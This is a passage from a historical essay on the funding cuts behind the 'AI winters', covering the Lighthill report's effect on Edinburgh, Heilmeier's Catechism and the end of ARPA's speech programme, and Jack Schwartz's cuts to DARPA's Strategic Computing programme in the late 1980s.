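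In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, with Lighthill facing Michie, McCarthy and Gregory. In a note in SAILDART (1990), McCarthy described an exchange that the broadcast left out. He had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored". He was writing some seventeen years later and got the year of the debate wrong. But if the story is accurate, it supports Agar's interpretation, because Lighthill was willing to apply the same standard to his own subject. McCarthy himself used the story to point out that researchers who ignored Lighthill's advice went on to make considerable advances on turbulence.

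McCarthy's review also admits that AI researchers had overpromised. Under the heading "Did We Deserve It?", he complained that people wrote papers announcing that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked. He also blamed the inventors of general schemes for intelligent behaviour, including the General Problem Solver, for publishing predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates. He asked them to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess programs would get past the experienced amateur level by 1978.

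### What Britain cut

It is hard to establish how much money British AI lost. Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, gives the standard view in the abstract of his talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which says that the report caused a drastic reduction in funding in Britain and across the world. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted a decade. But none of the three gives annual figures for SRC spending on AI, before or after 1973, so there is no spending series to check their accounts against.

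These accounts are also less independent than they seem. Chilton Computing describes the loss of confidence in nearly the same words as Howe, and Williams and colleagues say they base their chronology heavily on his. Much of the standard history of the British winter therefore comes from Howe, a participant who later ran the Edinburgh department for nineteen years. He had good access to the facts, but he lived through the shortage and may have seen the rest of the country from an Edinburgh perspective.

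There is better evidence about posts and organization. Edinburgh University set up its own review under Norman Feather, which reported in 1974. It recommended keeping AI research but replacing the separate units with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. The founders and their groups fared very differently:

- **Michie** received a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit and lost his central position.
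- **Longuet-Higgins** left for Sussex in 1974.
- **Bernard Meltzer**, who led the group on automated reasoning, became the first head of the new department.
- **Howe's group**, which studied how children learn with computers, also stayed, and Howe succeeded Meltzer in 1977.

Williams and colleagues call the following years "a lean time", and by 1979 the department, which had been one of the world's few centres of AI, had only four academic staff. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues say how many it had in 1973, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Some of the fall was a transfer within the university, because the theorists Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to its computer science department in 1979. Staff numbers also reflect the SRC's decisions only indirectly, since the university decided how to organize its own departments.

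Research continued on a smaller scale. Freddy II ran until 1976, and members of its team then developed a language for telling industrial robots what to do with objects. David Warren and his colleagues wrote an efficient version of Prolog, a logic programming language, which later influenced the Fifth Generation project in Japan. Bundy's group wrote a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. Teaching expanded too, with the department's first undergraduate course in 1974 and its first joint degree in 1982. Bundy (1983) wrote in *Edinburgh AI Dept*, a description posted to an internet newsgroup that September, that the department had "steadily built up" its teaching since its creation.

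In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) treats this kind of continuity as a reason to distrust the idea of AI winters, arguing that AI is a bundle of applications that kept developing when trust and funding were low. But four academics could carry on with good work despite a severe cut, so their continuity shows that the field survived but not that it had enough money.

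### Lighthill's defence and the return of funding

By 1982 the SRC had become the Science and Engineering Research Council and was reconsidering AI. Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research for the council that October. Agar reports that they recommended strengthening Edinburgh, with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Needham made this recommendation even though he had supported Lighthill's conclusions nine years earlier.

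John Kingman, then head of the council, sent the review to Lighthill for comment. Lighthill replied in November 1982 that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He said the old organization had driven out Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, but the new one let the main work go ahead while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He suggested that Kingman ask the university's principal to confirm this.

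Lighthill may have been right that the reorganization ended a damaging feud, and the research of the following years was good. But a department with four academic staff was hardly flourishing. The university could also have separated the founders without the country losing confidence in AI, and Howe describes the 1974 review as a response to tensions that an earlier reorganization had failed to reduce. Lighthill's letter therefore justifies the new department reasonably well but does little to justify the report.

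Large-scale support returned with the Alvey Programme, which the government launched in 1983, partly in response to Japan's plans. It paid for joint projects between British companies and universities in advanced information technology. The AI part grew out of a research council meeting in September 1982 on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the words artificial intelligence. Edinburgh's academic staff rose from four to fifteen. Alvey also funded a five-year project there on recognizing continuous speech, a problem on which Lighthill had called earlier spending wholly wasted. Georghiou, who co-wrote the programme's official evaluation, notes in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that a House of Lords committee went back to that evaluation a generation later, when it considered British AI policy.

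Howe attributes the recovery to a growing number of practical successes, particularly expert systems. These systems partly vindicated both Lighthill and his critics. They worked by storing detailed knowledge about a narrow subject, as Lighthill had said successful programs must. But according to McCarthy, DENDRAL, the program Lighthill had praised, came from AI research rather than ordinary automation. Much of the programming technology behind expert systems also came from the basic work that Lighthill had dismissed.

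### The four tests in the British case

The first test is whether the cuts followed missed targets that the funder had accepted, and there is little sign that they did. Neither Howe nor Bushell names a target that the SRC had set for Edinburgh, and the predictions Lighthill quoted came from letters to him, not from grant agreements. The best evidence for missed targets is Bushell's mention of "promised results".

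On the second test, the cuts did partly fall on the work that had promised most. Michie and his robotics work lost the most standing, and the sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, writes that AI's "surfeit of publicity" at Edinburgh had attracted hostility from other departments. But Fleck also attributes the hostility to the concentration of talent and to AI staff doing so much research and so little teaching. The last cause reflects resentment about workloads rather than disappointment with results. If Lighthill's test of usefulness had decided who lost, Michie should also have had a defence, since he and Howe had founded a company in 1969 to sell their programming language to industry.

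The council's own papers matter most for the third test, and they support the view that the funder had its own reasons. The SRC steered Lighthill before he had reached his conclusions. In 1972 a long-range panel of its own computing committee had also recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, so the council didn't have to treat Lighthill's opinion as decisive. However, the steering doesn't fully explain the cuts, since officials may have doubted AI partly because of its results.

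The fourth test, whether other research suffered as well, can't be applied without figures for the SRC's spending on AI and on neighbouring subjects.

The most plausible reading combines the first two explanations in sequence. Even if nobody had made bold predictions, Edinburgh's feuds and its request for an expensive computer would have given the SRC reasons to commission a report. But a feud at Edinburgh can't explain why the academic establishment elsewhere lost confidence in AI. Lighthill needed an argument that would convince other scientists, and the unfulfilled predictions helped him make one.

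Haigh's doubts about a general collapse in the 1970s apply less to Britain than to the United States, because Britain had only two main AI centres and one of them shrank to four academics.

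## ARPA's cuts of the early 1970s

American AI also had one dominant funder, but the United States had no single event equivalent to the Lighthill report. Accounts of an American winter in the 1970s usually merge three causes. Congress restricted military research by law in 1969. George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in late 1974, demanded practical results. And in 1976 the agency ended a five-year programme on understanding speech. The distinction matters because only the speech programme had a written target that researchers could miss. (Staff often still called the agency ARPA after it was renamed DARPA.)

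### The Mansfield Amendment

The Mansfield Amendment is a single sentence, section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the military from spending funds authorized by the Act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Act became law on 19 November 1969, so Haigh's date of 1973 is about four years too late.

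Nothing in the section concerns AI or computing. The Act authorized about $7.2 billion for military research and development, and ARPA's spending on basic AI research, which averaged roughly $5 million a year, was less than a thousandth of that. The restriction applied only to money authorized by that Act, which covered fiscal year 1970. Congress softened the wording in the following year's act, which required only that a project have a potential relationship to a military function.

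The Pentagon did act on the original wording. The Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the services and defense agencies to review all their active research projects, according to *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*, a later report to Senator Mike Mansfield from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress.

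The National Research Council blames the amendment for a swift decline in some of the military's support for basic research. Several of the Pentagon's basic research programmes in computer science moved to the National Science Foundation. Roberts, who then ran IPTO, and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military. Some members of Congress questioned research on chess and checkers programs.

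But the amendment probably wasn't the main cause of the cuts to AI in the mid-1970s. Roberts started the speech programme in 1971, after the amendment had passed, and committed $15 million to it. In the spring of 1975 Heilmeier was still trying to stop ARPA from funding AI as open-ended research, which would have been unnecessary if the amendment had already stopped it. The amendment seems to have mattered mostly because it encouraged officials to ask what the military was getting for its money.

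ARPA's previous director, Steve Lukasik, had demanded results from AI researchers several years before Heilmeier did. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum, who was one of the leaders of Stanford's DENDRAL project, recalls Lukasik asking around 1970 or 1971, "What has AI done for me lately?" Feigenbaum helped put together a long written answer that covered everything from the study of human thought to computer vision, and Lukasik was satisfied. Feigenbaum thinks DENDRAL convinced him, because it solved chemical problems that otherwise needed someone with a PhD, though he admits that this is a "very Stanford-centered view".

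### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier was an engineer who had worked on liquid crystal displays at the electronics company RCA and then supervised computing and electronics research at the Pentagon. In an interview about his time at the agency, Heilmeier (2007) said that he was director from late 1974 to the end of 1977. He read every ARPA order, the last document before the agency committed money to a project, which some of his predecessors had stopped doing. He and his staff also agreed on a set of questions for every project, which they called the Catechism. In slightly shortened form, they were:

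1. What are you trying to do? (The answer had to avoid jargon.)
2. How do people do it now, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
4. If you succeed beyond your wildest dreams, what difference will it make to national security?
5. What are the risks, and how do you plan to reduce them?
6. How long will it take, and what will it cost?
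7. What are the midterm and final exams?

Any funder might ask most of these questions. For basic research in AI, the hard ones were about national security and the exams. A researcher studying how a program could reason about mathematical proofs can explain what is new in the work, but can't honestly say which military task it will improve or when. The Catechism may therefore have encouraged overpromising, because impressive answers would have an advantage over modest ones. Van Lente describes a similar process, in which promises become requirements, except that here the funder demanded the promise.

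Heilmeier thought some of ARPA's AI research was good and some would take a very long time. He complained that AI researchers wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress and expected money without submitting interesting proposals. They replied that their job was basic research and his was to get them the money. He then gave them some military problems. One was to read Morse code and identify the sender from how he tapped the key. Another was to find submarines in the wavy lines that sonar recorders drew on paper, which some Navy staff could do by eye. He said that both sides compromised and that ARPA kept funding basic research in return. He recalled that researchers were reasonably successful with both problems.

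This is Heilmeier's own account, given thirty years later. Skinner also portrays him as a mediator between the Pentagon and the researchers. But a message from his first months as director shows that the people who ran ARPA's AI programme saw him as a threat.

### Licklider's Easter message

Licklider was back in charge of IPTO by then. On Easter Sunday 1975 he began a long message to the heads of the AI laboratories, including McCarthy at Stanford, Newell at Carnegie Mellon and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). He added to it after a meeting with Heilmeier and sent it on 2 April. Licklider (1975) complained that ARPA's front office was devaluing basic research in general and wanted quick solutions to current military problems. He described pressure on IPTO's work on speech, images and software as well as on AI.

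For AI, Heilmeier's instructions were already quite specific:

- ARPA would no longer fund the field as an open-ended stream of research.
- Most of the AI research that ARPA paid for would have to test how well existing methods could meet real defense needs.
- IPTO would ask the National Science Foundation or other agencies to take over basic AI research, or at least to pay a larger share.
- Some contracts would continue for only about six months at a time while researchers changed direction.
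- IPTO's AI budget would be the same in fiscal 1976 as in 1975, but it would now also have to pay for applied work.

The flat budget means that ARPA wasn't withdrawing from AI. IPTO was planning a new AI programme on "intelligent terminals", which Heilmeier left alone because its applications were clear. But any applied work now took money from basic research. American consumer prices also rose by about 9 percent in 1975, so a laboratory that wanted to carry on as before faced a real cut.

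Licklider explained the pressure by noting that ARPA had supported basic AI research for more than ten years, at a cost of over $50 million, so any director would naturally ask how it had improved national defense. Most people, when asked, answered "I don't know" or "nothing". IPTO's staff pointed to time-sharing, programming techniques and programs like DENDRAL that performed as well as human experts. Licklider thought these examples missed the point, because defense administrators really wanted to know "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

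This is a complaint about usefulness. Licklider doesn't mention any missed deadline or failed prediction. Heilmeier could have made the same complaint even if all of Simon's forecasts had come true, because a computer chess champion wouldn't have been an intelligent weapon system.

An older promise of military value had come from the funder's side. According to the National Research Council, Licklider claimed in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. Pentagon officials who had heard such claims had some reason to ask about them a decade later.

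Licklider had a motive to make the situation sound serious, since he wanted the laboratories' help in influencing Heilmeier. But he also admitted that IPTO had always been weak in its connections with the rest of the Defense Department. He proposed giving the university groups an engineering wing to put their ideas into use. He thought this would be good for basic science, which couldn't get along while "playing so much to itself". His budget would have to stay level or decline at first, but he hoped that successful applications would later bring more money for both kinds of research. He seems to have disagreed with Heilmeier mainly about who should judge research and how soon it should produce useful results.

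He shared the researchers' outlook more closely than any other official did, but he was also planning to return to MIT in September. He feared that Heilmeier would replace him with someone strongly committed to applications.

### How the pressure reached the laboratories

McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford sent IPTO a new proposal that summer. IPTO's first reaction, in a message of 25 August 1975, was mostly negative. The message identifies its author only as Terry, probably Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU, who had moved to Stanford. The proposal asked for considerably more money than IPTO had budgeted or had available, and the laboratory had not made one section more definite, although IPTO had asked it to. Headquarters was also unwilling to spend so much on "Formal Reasoning", because research on understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". On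 27 August, Russell (1975), writing for IPTO, told McCarthy that a final decision would have to wait for the results of a budget review with the director on 3 September.

The only part of the proposal to receive praise was the computer vision research, which the laboratory had already reoriented. This suggests that Heilmeier's policy worked partly by leading researchers to change their plans before anyone rejected them. Such changes wouldn't necessarily show up in ARPA's total spending on AI.

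Formal reasoning, McCarthy's own speciality, lost support because its main use was outside the military, which is the kind of loss the national security question in the Catechism would produce. IPTO didn't criticize the quality of the work or say that it had missed a target. However, the shortfall was relative to what Stanford had asked for. A laboratory that requests a large increase and gets the same amount as before may describe this as a cut, and neither August message gives Stanford's previous budget or what it finally received.

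Feigenbaum, who also worked at Stanford, had a much better experience. He remembers the Heilmeier years as a hard time to defend AI and get proposals approved, but he couldn't recall any cuts to his own budget, or only small ones. Licklider had earlier told him that he was asking for too little and should double his request. His ARPA budget grew from about $200,000 to $400,000, and later to about $800,000. He misdates Heilmeier's term to 1973 to 1975, so his memory of the details isn't fully reliable. But his good fortune is easy to explain. Sonar was one of the military problems that interested Heilmeier, and IPTO was joining a sonar project that used Feigenbaum's approach to AI.

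Feigenbaum had another large funder, the National Institutes of Health, which gave his group and its medical collaborators about a million dollars a year. Researchers without a medical application had no such alternative. Feigenbaum recalls that a typical National Science Foundation grant was $25,000 to $35,000 and that $75,000 was about the most anyone could expect. That was far too little to build a large experimental system, so Heilmeier's plan to pass basic AI research to the foundation would have worked only if the foundation had made much larger grants.

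It isn't clear how ARPA's total spending on AI changed from year to year. The National Research Council's annual figures for federal AI funding begin only in 1984. For the 1970s, the best evidence is Licklider's total of over $50 million in more than ten years and his statement that the 1976 budget would match the 1975 one. The National Research Council also says that when IPTO became stricter under Roberts, the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". Spending could still have fallen sharply in a particular year or at a particular laboratory, but this evidence doesn't fit the idea that ARPA abandoned AI in the early 1970s.

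### The speech programme

The Speech Understanding Research programme looks like the best American evidence for the broken-promises explanation, because it had agreed goals and ended with a demonstration. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reportedly said it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech. In 1969 he had published an angry letter in an acoustics journal about the scientists and engineers who thought it was possible.

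The aim was to understand continuous speech. People normally run their words together, so a program has to work out where each word begins and ends as well as which word it is. Limiting the topic makes this easier, because the program can rule out words that make no sense at that point.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisory board, which included Newell and Licklider, recommended a much easier goal:

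| | What Roberts wanted | What his advisers recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words |
| Speakers | Anyone | A limited number of people |
| Conditions | No stated limit | A quiet room and a restricted subject |

Here the funder set the very ambitious target and the researchers persuaded him to accept a tenth of the vocabulary, which is the opposite of the usual story about overpromising. Newell had put his name to Simon's ten-year predictions in 1958, so he wasn't cautious by temperament, but he was more careful about a goal that he and his colleagues would have to meet.

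Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with another five-year project. The annual sum was more than half of what ARPA had spent on basic AI research in an average year. The largest groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

When the five years were up, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. Nobody tested the system that SRI and System Development Corporation had built together. According to the National Research Council, HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But the programme's planners had not settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, and researchers argued about how the tests had been run. Some of them, including some of ARPA's research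 managers, believed the programme had failed. ARPA ended it without funding the second five years.

People could easily disagree about the same demonstration because "a restricted subject" could mean a subject so narrow that only a handful of words can follow any given word, or one in which hundreds can. The narrow version is much easier for a computer, even when both use a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Someone who had expected the harder version could honestly think that a system that recognized nearly every sentence in its test had still missed the goal.

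Licklider later said that the project had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". He thought it had failed to produce an impressive device to demonstrate, and that the time wasn't yet right to push for a workable system. He isn't a neutral witness, because he had helped set the goals and had run the office that paid for the work. But his explanation fits what he wrote in 1975, before the programme ended. ARPA's front office was already criticizing the speech research for not being tied to an application that the armed services would take over. Licklider reported that Heilmeier had been "very cool" toward speech understanding and had only just added it to his list of useful work, on condition that the military had a clear use for it.

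A system could meet the 1971 goals and still fail this condition, because soldiers and sailors don't usually work in quiet rooms or keep to a small approved vocabulary. The most likely explanation is therefore that HARPY roughly met a target that ARPA's management no longer valued. The unclear tests made the decision easier to defend, because anyone who wanted to end the programme could say that it had failed. Ohlander's second-hand account, in which the agency "sacrificed" speech to newer projects, fits this explanation. Heilmeier concentrated on six priorities he called "silver bullets", including stealth aircraft and better ways of locating submarines, and conceded in 2007 that he might have neglected other things as a result.

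The agency eventually paid for a careful review of the programme's achievements and failures. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research persuaded Robert Kahn to fund it, but Kahn became director of IPTO only in 1979, about three years after the programme ended.

### Whether the Lighthill report mattered in America

The National Research Council thinks that Lighthill influenced American funding. It says his report led the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI programme, the American Study Group, whose members included leading AI researchers. The panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and its work informed Heilmeier while he was still in his earlier Pentagon job. The two reviews then led ARPA to move money out of robotics, the area Lighthill had criticized most sharply. This particularly hurt SRI, which had committed itself heavily to robotics.

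Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who received Licklider's message, disagreed, saying of the report that "it didn't affect this country." The order of events also suggests that its influence was limited. Congress had required military relevance in 1969, and Lukasik had questioned the value of AI by about 1971, before Lighthill wrote the report. Licklider doesn't mention the report in 1975, though he discusses the reasons for Heilmeier's attitude at some length. He might have left it out of tact, but he was frank about other criticisms of AI.

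Lighthill probably did affect robotics, because the Defense Department set up a panel in response to his report and is unlikely to have then ignored the subject he had attacked. But Heilmeier didn't need Lighthill to prompt him to ask for military results. Their criteria also differed. For example, Lighthill thought highly of computer studies of the human brain, but researchers doing that work would have had trouble answering Heilmeier's question about national security.

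### Which explanation fits

The private papers are more informative here than in the British case. Licklider wrote to colleagues while Heilmeier was still making his decisions, and he described a dispute over what research is for. AI's results did matter, since a lack of military payoff counts as a kind of failure, but the agency had hardly applied that standard in the 1960s.

Other research suffered too. The Mansfield Amendment covered all defense research, and Licklider expected major deferrals in all of IPTO's basic research programmes. But AI received some of the most specific instructions, which Licklider attributed to the large amount ARPA had already spent on it. Without annual budgets for AI and neighbouring fields, nobody can say whether AI lost more than they did.

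The pattern of cuts also favours the view that ARPA was acting for its own reasons rather than reacting to overpromising. Formal reasoning had no deadline to miss, yet headquarters wanted to spend less on it. Feigenbaum's expert programs came with impressive claims, and they did well because they had uses. Robotics is the main exception, since Shakey had attracted some of the field's most extravagant publicity before ARPA turned away from robots. But a slow laboratory robot was also far from any military use, so either explanation fits.

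Of the three episodes, only speech had a specific target that the funder had accepted, and the best system probably met it. The broken-promises explanation can still account for the ARPA managers who believed that speech research had failed, but it can't explain why Heilmeier was already unenthusiastic about the programme before it finished.

Haigh's claim that there was no general collapse holds up fairly well for ARPA funding, at least until 1976. The evidence also supports his point that ARPA's strictness hit a few favoured laboratories hardest, although the effects varied widely even within Stanford. Researchers there who did basic work without an obvious application had good reason to remember these years as a winter, while Feigenbaum, whom ARPA also funded, could barely remember a cut.

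## DARPA's cuts of the late 1980s and the expert systems bust

Heilmeier left DARPA at the end of 1977, and a few years later the agency planned to spend more on AI than ever. Its Strategic Computing programme, launched in 1983, was meant to raise the computing office's annual AI budget from $14 million to $44 million. It also had far more written targets than the speech programme.

AI then lost DARPA funding twice, for different reasons. In 1986, a cut meant to reduce the deficit shrank computing funding sharply but AI funding only slightly. From late 1987, a new head of the computing office cut AI funding because he thought the field had run out of ideas. Companies lost faith in expert systems at about the same time, mostly because the systems were expensive to maintain.

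*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the DARPA side. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's files, but former employees gave them many documents kept in attics and basements.

### What DARPA promised Congress

Robert Kahn, the director of IPTO, wanted new money for three fields he thought were ready to advance: microelectronics, computer architecture (how a machine's processors and memory fit together) and AI. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He expected only one or two military applications to get very far in that time.

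Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, liked the idea but didn't think Congress would fund it in that form. When he raised it privately with members of Congress and their aides, they were friendly but advised him to come back with a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper therefore wanted products that a general could picture, with dates and measures of progress. He also found Japan's Fifth Generation project a useful argument for new money, though he didn't consider it a major threat.

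Kahn expected applications too, but he distrusted any promise to deliver a particular one by a particular date. He compared it to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Researchers working on new problems have to change direction as some approaches fail and others become possible, and a fixed target can make them keep spending money on the original plan. Cooper replied that without measures of progress nobody could say why the programme should cost $700 million rather than $600 million, or whether it was working. Licklider and Heilmeier had disagreed about much the same thing in 1975, but this time the director also had to win over a Congress worried about the national debt.

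In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had the plan rewritten by Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had joined DARPA the month before. Kahn agreed to supply the dated milestones only if the document named no authors.

The result, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised one application for each of the armed services. Roland and Shiman give the main specifications:

- An autonomous land vehicle for the Army would drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its way by landmarks, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back.
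- A pilot's associate for the Air Force would help with everything from navigation to battle tactics. By 1993 its expert systems were supposed to simulate 100 seconds of events in 20 seconds.
- A battle management system for the Navy would estimate the enemy's forces, propose attacks, simulate the results and explain its reasoning, using about 20,000 rules.

These goals far exceeded what existing systems could do. Expert systems then had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The vehicle alone would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Its vision system would need to execute at least 10 billion instructions a second, while machines of the time managed 30 to 40 million, and the computer could take up no more than 15 cubic feet.

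DARPA described the state of AI very generously in its plan, writing that the methods for mechanizing "practical knowledge, common sense, and expert knowledge" had "solidified". This was roughly true of expert knowledge in narrow subjects, but not of common sense. Doug Lenat, who was just starting the Cyc project, estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years.

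The plan budgeted $50 million for fiscal 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and about $600 million in total over the first five years. Military applications received only $6 million of the first $50 million and $27 million of the $150 million. Cooper sold the programme by its applications, but most of the early money was for the general research that Kahn wanted. DARPA left the figures for 1987 and 1988 blank, to be settled according to the programme's progress. This is an example of a promise becoming a requirement, as Van Lente describes.

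The plan's timing was also flawed. Work on the applications began at the same time as the research they depended on, so the engineers had to start with existing technology and leave room for inventions that might never arrive. In a draft from the summer of 1983, the planners had admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs".

It is unclear who was overpromising. Cooper insisted on the dates, but Kahn got them by asking specialists around the country, mostly people DARPA already funded, where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. He told them to be ambitious but realistic. Roland and Shiman report that computer scientists welcomed the money but doubted the claims, and that commentators seemed to regard any exaggeration as DARPA's problem. Few people warned, as Drew McDermott did in 1984, that a failed vehicle could damage the whole field.

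### The deficit cut of 1986

Strategic Computing was in its third fiscal year when Congress cut the Defense Department's research budget, which cost DARPA $47.5 million. Then, in December 1985, President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. The act cut $11.7 billion from the fiscal year already under way, half of it from defense. Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile defense programme, so the rest of the defense budget took larger cuts.

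Together the two cuts took $121 million from DARPA's technical offices. The two computing offices, IPTO and the Engineering Applications Office (which ran the vehicle project), absorbed 62 percent of the loss and merged that spring to form ISTO. Computing lost much more than the weapons offices, which the deficit doesn't explain. Part of the reason was probably that James Tegnalia, who was acting director in late 1985 and remained influential afterwards, cared more about weapons than computers. He held back Strategic Computing money and favoured a new programme on armour and anti-tank weapons, which received $40 million in 1987.

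It is easy to misread the budget figures for these years, because they cover different things:

| Budget line | What it includes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | Everything in the two computing offices | $244.5 million (January 1986) | $169.4 million (July 1986) | −31% |
| Strategic Computing: AI | Only this programme's AI, without DARPA's basic AI research | $21.5 million (planned for 1986) | $19.8 million (1986) | −8% |
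| Strategic Computing: architectures | Only this programme's work on new computer designs | Nearly $40 million (January 1986) | Under $25 million (August 1986) | About −38% |
| AI and robotics | Basic research and Strategic Computing together | $47 million (1987) | Under $31 million (1989) | At least −34% |

The first three lines compare early and late versions of one year's budget, while the last compares two years. The last line also includes basic research, so the rise from $19.8 million in the second line to $47 million in the fourth doesn't mean AI's budget more than doubled between 1986 and 1987. The comparable figure for Strategic Computing's AI in 1987 is $22.9 million, slightly more than before the cut.

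The 1986 cut therefore hit computer architecture much harder than AI. AI lost about a twelfth of its planned funding in the programme and recovered it within a year, while architecture lost more than a third and fell further in 1987, to $20.7 million. If DARPA's managers had been punishing AI for broken promises, they would hardly have cut hardware more deeply.

Even after the cuts, Strategic Computing was still growing, though more slowly than its managers had hoped. It spent $68.2 million in 1985 and had $104 million to spend in 1986, about half as much again, but it had expected $142 million. The shortfall still did damage. For example, Carnegie Mellon got one autonomous vehicle instead of five, and some application projects never received the parallel computers (machines with many processors working on a problem at once) they had been waiting for.

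### Jack Schwartz and the second cut

Jack Schwartz made the cut that researchers remember as the winter. A mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, he was already sceptical of AI when he took over ISTO in the autumn of 1987. In an encyclopedia article published that year, he complained that researchers had found no general principles behind intelligence. In his view, AI's successes were separate pieces of clever programming, with no theory that would carry over from one problem to the next. He thought expert systems had become useful only by giving up most of AI's original goals.

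Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle, but he thought computers were still too slow and existing methods failed on larger problems. Lighthill had made the same complaint about the methods. Schwartz argued that more money wouldn't help because it couldn't buy a fundamental new idea, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon.

Schwartz explained his approach to funding by comparing swimmers and surfers. A swimmer chooses a destination and struggles toward it whatever the current, which was how he saw Strategic Computing's pursuit of machine intelligence. A surfer waits for a good wave and rides it. An IBM official had told Schwartz that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, and his own budget was tiny by comparison. He thought it could make a difference only in subjects that were already moving quickly.

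He decided that the wave was parallel computing, which was also his own research interest. He had worked out the key concept behind a parallel computer at New York University, and he first dealt with DARPA when he applied for Strategic Computing money to develop it. He wasn't a neutral judge of which subject deserved the money, though that doesn't make his criticism of AI wrong.

Schwartz toured the laboratories and made researchers justify their funding. Richard Fikes, who led the work at the expert systems company IntelliCorp, recalled that each research leader had to stand alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall and defend a project in fifteen minutes or less. He called it "Kafkaesque". At Carnegie Mellon, Newell and his colleague Raj Reddy led a half-hour presentation of measured progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement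 and, when asked what he meant, said he "didn't see any new ideas". Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz treated him fairly.

Schwartz's verdict on Carnegie Mellon was wrong as a statement about performance. The university's speech system could recognize 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker in January 1986, and by 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though it took ten times as long as the speaker did. But Schwartz was judging the work by its contribution to theory, which was what he wanted to fund. Faster machines and careful engineering can make a system much better without any advance in theory.

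Schwartz was more clearly right about expert systems. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led research at the expert systems company Teknowledge, wrote an encyclopedia article in 1987 describing plans for systems with 10,000 rules or more that would run at least a hundred times faster. When he revised it for the 1992 edition, he made no predictions about speed and wrote that the field still had no theory of how to enlarge such systems while keeping their behaviour understandable. Hayes-Roth had strong reasons to defend expert systems, so his revision is good evidence for Schwartz's criticism.

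### What Schwartz cut and what he spared

DARPA's expert systems budget grew from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, but Schwartz cut it to $3 million by 1990. He also cut the agency's basic AI programme from a planned $30.6 million to $21.8 million. But he increased funding for speech recognition, which was making progress toward standard tests that allowed researchers to compare systems. He began funding research on neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks of the time ignored or dismissed, and on machine learning.

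Schwartz ended the autonomous land vehicle program. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates its abandonment to the end of 1987. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had fallen behind schedule in 1986, but after an overhaul the vehicle passed its obstacle avoidance tests in 1987. But the Army had shown much less interest in it than in a battle planning system that DARPA had added later. Roland and Shiman also think the demonstrations harmed the research. Martin Marietta's engineers so feared failing in public that they avoided many of the new techniques coming out of the laboratories, although Cooper had expected the vehicle to pull new technology into use.

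Research on self-driving vehicles survived this decision. Schwartz raised the budget of NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle, partly because of the high reputation of the project's leader, Takeo Kanade. NavLab could drive only at low speeds on the paths of a Pittsburgh park.

Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, had recruited Schwartz and pressed him to cut AI and the applications even further. In November 1987 the two managers of the AI programme, Robert Simpson and Allen Sears, called Reddy for help. The front office was asking them questions very similar to Heilmeier's: what the field had accomplished, how anyone could measure its progress and what breakthroughs to expect in the next decade.

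Simpson fought back with a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in use or working as prototypes. He said the price of a single bomber would pay for AI research for the next ten years. This didn't persuade Schwartz, but it convinced Fields, who had become DARPA's director by the time Schwartz left in September 1989. Fields restored much of the basic AI programme's money for 1991, so the worst of the cut to basic research seems to have lasted two or three years.

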